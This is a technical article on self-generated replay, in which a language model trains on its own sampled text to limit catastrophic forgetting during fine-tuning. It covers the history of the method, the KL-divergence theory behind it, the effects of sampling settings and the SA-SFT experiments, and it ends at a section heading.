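# Replaying a language model's own generated text to prevent forgetting during fine-tuning

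## Forgetting, replay and text generated by the model itself

Self-generated replay is a method for fine-tuning a language model without damaging its existing abilities. Before fine-tuning, the model generates text. The developer mixes this text with the new training data and trains the model on both. The method belongs to continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a network can learn one thing after another. It descends from experiments on small neural networks in the 1990s.

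A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

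where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $x_t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The same probabilities allow the model to write. A program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training in prediction is therefore also training in producing text that resembles the training data, and self-generated replay depends on this.

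Pretraining applies the procedure to a very large corpus, often trillions of tokens, and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised set, called the downstream data. An instruction-tuned model is a base model fine-tuned on conversations so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. A chat template formats each conversation with special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers usually leave the user's tokens out of the loss, which is called loss masking. This is a problem for replay because, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models*, such a model may be unable to write user prompts, and it is not clear how anyone would collect prompts that cover the whole of pretraining. They instead use BOS sampling, in which the model generates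 text from only the beginning-of-sequence token, with no prompt or chat template.

### How a network loses what it knew

Forgetting occurs when further training removes earlier abilities or raises the loss on earlier data. The classic demonstration is a 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A small network learned to correctly answer all 17 sums that involve adding one, then began learning the 17 sums that involve adding two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

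Networks forget because the same weights store everything they learn. This sharing lets a network generalise from one case to another, but it also means that an update to fit new material changes weights that the old material depends on. A low score on the old material sometimes overstates the loss. French describes networks that seemed to have lost everything and then relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

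Large language models show a milder form of this forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7b-chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, on tool calls, on school mathematics and on programming. They then tested every copy on all three.

| Test (score in %) | Before | After tool-call data | After maths data | After code data |
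|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (OpenFunctions) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 21.5 | 31.9 | 23.2 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 18.9 |

The model that learned tool calls lost more than a quarter of its score in mathematics. Its drop in code looks as steep but amounts to only six of HumanEval's 164 problems. The average over the three tests rose slightly, from 20.8 to 22.0, so the average alone doesn't show the forgetting. Fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics also reduced the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, from 99.8% to 82.1%.

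### Three remedies, and the trouble with the simplest

One family of remedies penalises changes to the weights. The best-known member is elastic weight consolidation, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

$$L_{\text{task B}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k s_k\,(w_k - a_k)^2 .$$

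Each weight $w_k$ behaves as if a spring tied it to $a_k$, its value at the end of task A. The spring's stiffness $s_k$ comes from the Fisher information, which estimates how much the network's performance on task A depends on that weight. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters overall. The stiffness needs to differ between weights. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues made every spring equally stiff, the network kept more of its performance on task A but could not learn task B properly.

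A different approach gives each task its own parameters. Progressive neural networks, for example, freeze the part of the network that learned the old task and add a new column of units for the next one. This preserves the old skill, but the network grows with every task. Other designs divide a fixed-size network among the tasks, and some of these require the number of tasks to be set in advance. Adding parameters does not by itself protect a model that uses old and new weights together. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with LoRA, a popular technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, the model learned less and forgot more than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

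Replay leaves the network as it is and changes the data. It mixes material that stands for earlier training into the new run, so that the total loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}} .$$

An update that would ruin the old behaviour now raises the second term. The replay ratio is the amount of replay data relative to downstream data. A developer can replay all the old data or only a small sample, and can also use the stored examples to check updates instead of training on them. The method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) alters any update that would increase the loss on the stored examples. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) proves for a simplified classifier that a network can forget a task even while it is still training on all the old data, if the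 noise in later tasks outweighs the useful signal in the earlier one.

For most language models, the old data isn't available to replay. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and fine-tune the weights but seldom publish the pretraining corpus. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 27 open-weight releases. Developers adequately reported the size of the corpus for 23 releases, but how they had acquired the data for only five. One release met the standard for disclosing public datasets, and none had documentation that would let an outsider reproduce the data. Newer releases are not consistently better documented. Meta named the sources of the first Llama's corpus and the share of each, but its reports on later Llama models contain no equivalent list.

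The exceptions include all 14 fully open releases in the same audit, which met the standard for reproducible data. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has public post-training data, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron using a mixture of that data and new text generated by the unmodified Nemotron. When the original data isn't public, a developer who wants replay has to either generate text or use a substitute corpus, which is public text used in place of the original. For example, the open training data of OLMo 3 can replace the missing data of a Llama model.

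### From random inputs to a model that can write

Generated replay predates current language models. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, in which one feeds random inputs to a trained network, records its outputs, and trains it on these input-output pairs together with the new task. The pairs need not resemble real examples, because preserving the network's outputs on the random inputs should also preserve much of its behavior on other inputs. The method works for associating simple binary patterns but breaks down for richer inputs such as photographs, because random pixels almost never resemble the images that matter.

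Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the random inputs with realistic ones. They paired a solver, which performs the tasks, with a generator, a second network that learns to produce images like those seen so far. When task $i$ arrives, the previous generator $G_{i-1}$ supplies imitation inputs $x'$ and the previous solver supplies the answers. The new solver minimises

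$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big],$$

where $D_i$ is the new data and $r$ its share of the mixture. The second term contains no real old data at all. On a sequence of tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, this kept accuracy on every task close to its full level, while random noise paired with the old solver's answers did not help. The generator was the weak point, since the method could only preserve what the generator could imitate, and the generator itself had to keep learning without forgetting.

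A single language model can both perform tasks and generate the old examples to replay. In *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019), the smallest GPT-2 model learned each task in two formats: producing the answer from a passage and a question, and producing the passage, question and answer from a special token alone. Before each new task, it generated imitation examples of the earlier tasks, up to a fifth as many as there were new examples, and then trained on the mixture. After five tasks in sequence, the average score was 51.5 with plain fine-tuning, 74.3 with LAMOL, and 76.0 with the same procedure using real old examples. Training on all the tasks together gave 76.6.

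So generated examples recovered most of the performance lost to forgetting, and real ones did slightly better. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), a survey, treats the performance of replaying stored examples as a strict upper bound on that of generated replay. LAMOL's results fit that view when the two kinds of replay are equal in amount. But it is easy to generate more text, and in a smaller experiment with three tasks, generated examples at a replay ratio of 0.2 averaged 79.7, about the same as the 79.4 from real examples at a ratio of 0.05.

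GPT-2 still had to learn, task by task, how to generate the examples it would later need. A modern language model can already produce text much like its original corpus when fine-tuning begins, because pretraining taught it to generate text. Replay therefore requires neither a second network nor stored examples. Marek and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. This forgetting disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each stage.

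That frozen copy, the model as it was before the current fine-tuning, is called the reference model. Self-generated replay uses text from the reference model, while external replay uses text written by people or another model. The toy tasks are an easy case because a sample is either a proper sum or not, and the model has only learned a few such formats. For natural tasks, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* that self-written examples often match the real tasks poorly and vary in quality. Methods such as Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, which prompts a model with a few old examples to get new ones, filter the output for that reason.

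### Other uses of a model's own text

Self-generated replay adds the model's own text to the downstream data without changing that data. Two other techniques also train a model on its own text to limit forgetting, and people often conflate them with replay.

Yang and colleagues have the model rewrite the downstream training data. The model sees each question with its reference answer and writes its own response, which replaces the reference answer in training. For mathematics, they keep the rewritten response only if its final result matches the original. Their idea is that the model has less to unlearn when the training answers are already in its own style. After training on rewritten tool calls, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 36.6 on tool calls, 29.1 in mathematics and 15.2 in code, compared with 34.8, 21.5 and 9.8 after training on the original answers.

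The other technique trains the model on its own attempts at the new task. Reinforcement learning does this, using an external score to determine which attempts to reinforce. A 2026 method by Shenfeld and colleagues does it without a score. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the current model writes the completions, and the same model with a demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher. This method and that of Yang and colleagues are both abbreviated SDFT. Text written by the model in training, or by a very recent copy, is called on-policy data. Self-generated replay is on-policy only at the start of the run, because the model's weights then change while the replay corpus usually stays as the reference model wrote it.

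Rewritten answers and attempts at the new task both stay within the subject of the downstream data, so they protect other abilities indirectly, by reducing how much fine-tuning changes the model. A replay corpus, by contrast, can cover unrelated subjects, such as recipes, Python and medical abstracts, while the model learns tool calls. Replay also leaves the expert's answer intact, which is useful when the model is too weak at the new task to produce a decent attempt or a faithful rewrite. Developers can combine these techniques.

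### Targets and measures

Replay text can enter the loss in two ways. With hard targets, the model trains on it as on any other text and learns to predict the single token that appears at each position. With soft targets, it trains to match the reference model's whole next-token distribution there. The usual penalty for a mismatch is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

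with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Suppose the reference model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. A hard target contains one of the two words, whichever the sampling happened to pick, and a soft target contains both with their weights. On text from the reference model the two kinds of target pull the weights the same way on average, but hard targets do so more noisily.

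The most direct measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on text that represents the model before fine-tuning. *MixSD* (2026) defines it as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_D) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta^*)$, the loss on the reference model's distribution after fine-tuning on data $D$ minus the loss before. This measure detects small changes but doesn't show which abilities got worse, so researchers also compare scores on standard tests before and after fine-tuning, as in the table above.

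When a model learns several tasks in a row, the usual summary is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. For $T$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Each term is the final score on an old task minus the score from just after the model learned it. If a model scores 80 and 70 on its first two tasks when it learns them, and 74 and 71 after learning a third, backward transfer is $(-6+1)/2 = -2.5$. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means later training improved scores on earlier tasks. Some work reverses the sign. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), for example, reports a "negative backward transfer" for which lower is better.

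Backward transfer should be reported with accuracy scores, because a model that learns little has little to forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on rotated images of digits, using a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 56%. Their method reached 86%, with a backward transfer of +0.05.

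## Why training on a model's own samples holds its behaviour in place

*MixSD* defines forgetting as the rise in loss on text from the reference model, so an obvious remedy is to keep training on that text. The average loss on this text is lowest when the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The average gradient from replay is therefore zero at the start, and once the downstream data has changed the model, replay pushes it back toward its original behaviour.

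### The loss on a model's own samples

Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's distribution over whole texts and $p_\theta$ that of the model in training. Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ splits the average loss on the reference model's texts into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]}_{H(p_{\text{ref}})} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)}.$$

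The entropy $H(p_{\text{ref}})$ measures how unpredictable the reference model's text is. It doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. Marek and colleagues use this identity to justify ordinary next-token training on self-generated text. The identity also shows that the measure in *MixSD*, the rise in loss, equals the KL divergence, because the loss before fine-tuning equals the entropy.

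The divergence between whole texts is a sum over next-token predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The sum weights each context $x_{<t}$ in proportion to how often the reference model generates it, so rare contexts contribute almost nothing.

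KL divergence is never negative, and at the start of fine-tuning it is zero because the two models are identical. The starting weights $\theta^*$ are therefore a minimum, where the gradient must vanish. One can also check this directly:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]\Big|_{\theta^*} = -\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\bigg|_{\theta^*} = -\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)\bigg|_{\theta^*} = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

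The last steps hold because probabilities always sum to one: whatever probability some texts gain, others lose.

The same calculation works for each prompt separately. People can therefore write the prompts for a replay corpus, as long as the reference model writes the responses and the loss covers only the responses. If the loss also covers the prompts, those prompts act as external text.

The expected loss on replayed samples is lowest when the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning, whether or not that behaviour was correct. If the model tended to generate a false claim, its samples will contain that claim about as often as its normal output did, and replay will preserve it along with everything else.

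### What happens after the first step

Replay begins to matter once the downstream data has moved the weights by some amount $\Delta\theta$. Near the start the divergence has no constant or linear part, which leaves a quadratic:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*+\Delta\theta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)^\top\Big]_{\theta^*}.$$

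The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives as the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the point where the two models are equal. The approximation's error grows with the cube of the step's length, according to *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024).

Consider a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in direction $d$. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[(d\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x))^2\big].$$

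The expression in brackets is the squared rate at which the log-probability of a text changes as the weights move along $d$. Moving in a direction that barely changes the probabilities of the model's own texts carries almost no penalty, and the penalty grows as the direction changes them more strongly. Doubling the length of a step quadruples the penalty.

The gradient of this penalty is $F\Delta\theta$, so the pull back towards the start grows with distance, as with a spring. Suppose the downstream gradient along one direction has a roughly constant size $g$, and the penalty has curvature $f$ along that direction. With a replay weight of $\lambda$, the model settles where the two gradients balance, at a distance of $g/(\lambda f)$, so it moves much further where $f$ is small than where $f$ is large. Replay therefore mainly blocks changes that would alter old behaviour, and it need not slow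 learning in general, because a model with enough spare capacity can learn in other ways. The divergence remaining at the balance point is $g^2/(2\lambda^2 f)$, so doubling $\lambda$ halves the movement and cuts forgetting to a quarter.

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes each weight for moving away from its old value, uses the same quadratic but makes two simplifications that a penalty on the model's outputs does not. It keeps only the diagonal of $F$, which ignores how weights interact, and it continues to use the curvature from the starting point after the model has moved away.

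Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these other facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With a KL penalty towards a frozen copy that had trained for one epoch on known facts, it fell by only about 2 points. Final accuracy was 0.91 with the KL penalty, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 with elastic weight consolidation and the other weight-based methods. The KL penalty applied to the training questions themselves, so the experiment tested soft targets without a replay corpus.

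Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing a one-layer transformer mathematically. They argue that weight penalties slow forgetting without changing where training ends up, whereas replay changes the end point. Their argument assumes that some of the weights that store a fact have low measured importance, so the penalty barely constrains them. In their experiments, elastic weight consolidation delayed forgetting but did not reduce the final amount of forgetting.

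### Why external text pulls the model away

Now suppose the replay text comes from another source, with distribution $q$. The same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The loss is now lowest when the model's distribution equals $q$. Training on this text with hard targets therefore teaches the model to imitate the text's source, starting with the first update.

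A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Say that in some context the reference model gives tokens A, B and C the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while in the external text they follow with frequencies (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target frequencies:

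$$\text{own samples: } (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) - (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0, 0, 0),$$

$$\text{external text: } (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) - (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) = (0.3, -0.2, -0.1).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so fine-tuning on the external text lowers the logit of A and raises those of B and C. One update of the logits with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about (0.59, 0.28, 0.13). If training continues to the minimum, the probabilities reach (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the model's divergence from the reference model is 0.18.

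This can happen even when the external text contains no errors, because a careful human writer may prefer B where the model prefers A. The SA-SFT experiments, which mix self-generated dialogues into fine-tuning data, rest on a theory that forgetting is this kind of drift in style. The strength of the pull depends on how far $q$ is from $p_{\text{ref}}$. It should be weak for the original pretraining data, because pretraining has already brought the model close to that distribution.

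Soft targets remove the initial pull no matter who wrote the text. If the context comes from an external document but the target is the reference model's own next-token distribution, the logit gradient at the start is again (0, 0, 0). The external source still determines which contexts the penalty covers. Marek and colleagues found that substitute text prevented forgetting with soft targets and worsened it with hard ones.

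### The noise in single tokens

The zero gradient for own samples is an average. With hard targets, each position in the replay text contains only one token, and each possible token gives a gradient that isn't zero:

| Token in the sample | Probability | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| B | 0.2 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| C | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) |

The three gradients cancel when weighted by their probabilities. For the first logit, the sum is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0. But a single gradient has a root-mean-square length of 0.68, almost twice the 0.37 of the average gradient from the external text. Averaging over more tokens reduces this noise, to about 0.07 for 100 independent draws, while the average gradient from the external text stays at 0.37 however much of that text is added.

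A soft target contains all three probabilities at once, so at the start its gradient is zero at every position, not just on average. Later in the run, some randomness remains because the contexts still come from sampled texts. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that, when estimating the divergence, using the full next-token distribution in place of the sampled token keeps the estimate correct on average and never increases its variance. Soft targets require the developer to store the reference model's probabilities or run that model during training.

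The cancellation also requires fresh samples. Suppose a small replay corpus contains the context ten times, followed by A eight times and by B and C once each. Its frequencies are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so its average gradient is (−0.1, 0.1, 0). A single pass over the corpus does little harm, but each further pass pushes the model in the same direction, and it begins to memorise the sample's chance frequencies. A larger corpus reduces this problem.

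### How sampling settings break the guarantee

The derivation requires samples from the model's actual distribution, but many people lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and often use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. Both usually make the text read better, but they also change the distribution that replay preserves.

A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes about (0.81, 0.14, 0.05). Top-p sampling at 0.9 then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A and B total 0.95, so top-p sampling excludes C, and rescaling gives about (0.86, 0.14, 0).

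The average logit gradient at the start is now about (−0.16, 0.06, 0.10), so training raises A and lowers the other two. Training can keep lowering the probability of C indefinitely, because its target is zero. When that probability reaches 0.001, with A and B near their targets, the divergence from the reference model is about 0.39, twice what it would be if the model had fully adopted the external text. Training on a model's own samples can therefore do more damage than training on external text if the sampling settings cut off rare tokens.

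Marek and colleagues avoid this by sampling at temperature 1. Filtering raises the same problem, since removing clumsy or incorrect samples changes the distribution. That may be worthwhile when the removed text was bad, but replay then changes the model as well as preserving it. Soft targets are less sensitive to these choices, provided they use the reference model's unaltered probabilities. In the example, they would still give C a probability of 0.1 wherever the context appears, although altered sampling makes unusual contexts appear less often.

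### Knowledge that never appears in the samples

Even with perfect sampling, the penalty directly protects only the contexts in the replay corpus. Consider a piece of knowledge that appears in one of every 10,000 samples. The chance that 10,000 independent samples all miss it is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

If the model knows many facts that each appear about once in 10,000 samples, a corpus of 10,000 samples will lack about 37% of them. Tripling the corpus reduces the share to 5%. If the facts each appear only once in a million samples, the original corpus will lack 99% of them, and no practical increase in size would help much.

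A fact missing from the corpus may still survive. The weights that store it also store other things, and the penalty may hold those weights in place for that reason. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty preserved facts that were not in the training data but were of the same types as facts that were.

Protection is less reliable for skills that have little in common with the replayed text. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on 5,000 synthetic news articles with and without a KL penalty. On hard mathematics problems, the penalty helped the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 much more than the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and to 36.2 with it, while the larger model's fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without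 it and to 27.6 with it. A developer who wants to preserve mathematical skill is therefore safer including mathematics in the replay corpus.

Wang, Shang and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They invented biographies of 120,000 people, pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on five-sixths of them, and then trained it on the rest. When they replayed the original pretraining biographies, one text about every person prevented more forgetting than two texts about half of them. They also had the model generate the replay text, in an amount equal to the new text, and found that retention depended heavily on the prompts. When the model generated from special tokens, as in LAMOL, its top choice for the start of an answer was correct for only 21% of the old facts. This figure was 19% with random fragments of the new biographies as prompts, and 56% with fragments selected because they received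 the most attention from the model. In all three cases, the model was correct for about 94% of the new facts.

Fine-tuning probably puts knowledge that resembles the new data most at risk. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places with realistic names, and its errors about real places increased sharply with the number of new facts. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A rare fact unrelated to the new data may therefore survive without replay, while a fact about a similar subject may need replayed samples that include it.

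### Evidence that divergence and forgetting go together

The identity above shows that replay limits the KL divergence on the reference model's own text, but not that low divergence preserves the abilities people care about. The two main studies of this question compare reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on a new task. Neither uses replay, and both measure the divergence on prompts from the new task, not on text that represents the old behaviour.

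In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. They trained dozens of models for each task, using different settings. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and had no explicit KL penalty, yet they retained much more of the model's earlier performance than ordinary fine-tuning did at the same level of success on the new task. Among the language models, a curve predicting forgetting from the divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation.

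They pretrained a small network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of a 4, so a model could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The change in the weights explained 58% when scaled by Fisher information, and the total unscaled change explained 34%.

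They then made training labels that were fully accurate and kept the network as close as possible to its original predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations because it deliberately changes the divergence while keeping the training method fixed.

The three-token example shows why the labels matter. Suppose A and C are both correct and B is wrong. Keeping only the reference model's correct samples gives the target (0.875, 0, 0.125), whose divergence from the reference model is 0.22 (measured here from the new distribution to the old). A teacher that always answers C is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples always gives the fully accurate distribution closest to the reference model. They also prove, for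 a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the closest accurate solution the model can represent.

They say they cannot explain why a change on the new task should disrupt old knowledge, and later tests found a weaker relationship. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). After training on each task, they measured the average drop on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, were as follows.

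| Training method | IFEval: drop / KL | MMLU: drop / KL | Countdown: drop / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answers | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Own answers, generated once | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop on every task. But of the other two methods, the one with the lower divergence led to slightly more forgetting after training on MMLU or Countdown. Divergence values also aren't comparable between tasks, since a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown came with no forgetting, while one of 61.1 on IFEval came with a drop of 26 points. Across the models, methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues calculated the divergence, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52.

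Padmanabhan and colleagues checked the relationship for models trained on documents. Their eight correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55. All four correlations for news articles were positive, and three of the four for biomedical papers were negative. Each came from only six runs, so chance could easily produce values of this size. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that greater divergence accompanied more forgetting in training with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights. There was no such relationship with GRPO, though GRPO caused little forgetting.

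These results weaken the case for using divergence on the new task as a general measure of forgetting. They matter less for replay, which limits divergence on text that represents the old behaviour. A model can change its answers to arithmetic puzzles a great deal and still write everything else as before. The experiments in *MixSD* are closer to the theory of replay because they compare the direction of the weight change with Fisher information estimated on general tests. Across about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes, forgetting was greater when updates were concentrated in sensitive directions, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.82. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.34. The Fisher estimate used examples from the same benchmarks that measured the forgetting, which probably made it a better predictor.

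Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers to a new task. Using answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, as the table shows. This appears to contradict the case for self-generated text, but the answers covered only the new task, so no part of the loss represented the model's other behaviour. Keeping only the correct answers also meant that the gradient at the start was not zero. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least as well as with the larger model's answers.

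In a simulation where one bell curve represented old knowledge and another the new task, ordinary fine-tuning damaged the old curve because the training samples came only from the new one. Replay adds samples from the old curve. These samples should come from the reference model throughout the run. If a developer regenerated them with the partly trained model, replay would begin to preserve any forgetting that had already occurred.

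## Self-dialogues mixed into fine-tuning data: the SA-SFT experiments

Self-augmented supervised fine-tuning, or SA-SFT, is a simple form of self-generated replay for chat models. The reference model writes both the questions and the answers, and training uses hard targets. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, tested the method on five models and found that a model's own dialogues usually prevented more forgetting than public conversation data did. They attribute this to style, arguing that much forgetting comes from the unfamiliar style of the downstream data rather than from a loss of knowledge. Their results are stronger evidence for the method than for this explanation.

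### How a chat model writes its own questions

Chat models normally answer questions, so the first problem is getting one to ask them. SA-SFT uses a method that Xu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Magpie* (2024). The program gives the model only the special tokens that open a user's turn, with nothing after them. A question usually follows those tokens, so the model continues by writing one. The program then puts the question into the ordinary chat template and has the model answer it. Each dialogue therefore takes two draws from the reference model,

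$$x'_j \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid p_j),\qquad y'_j\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x'_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the nearly empty prompt, $x'_j$ the question and $y'_j$ the answer.

Xu and colleagues report that the method produces good questions, even though loss masking might seem to prevent this. They suspect that such models implicitly memorise the distribution of instructions, but they did not test this.

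More than half of the questions that Llama 3 70B wrote this way were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. Generating a corpus of 10,000 dialogues with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 costs about $1.20.

The method does not work fully with Llama 2, so Sun and colleagues gave those models an ordinary request, "Give me some questions about everyday life". This kind of "bait prompt" comes from Crescent, a method for improving a model's mathematics with its own text. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Crescent. The everyday-life request probably narrowed the range of subjects in the Llama 2 dialogues.

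By default, SA-SFT samples at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, and stops generating after 256 tokens. The three-token example above used the same sampling settings, so here too the average gradient on the replay text is not exactly zero at the start of training.

### The main comparison

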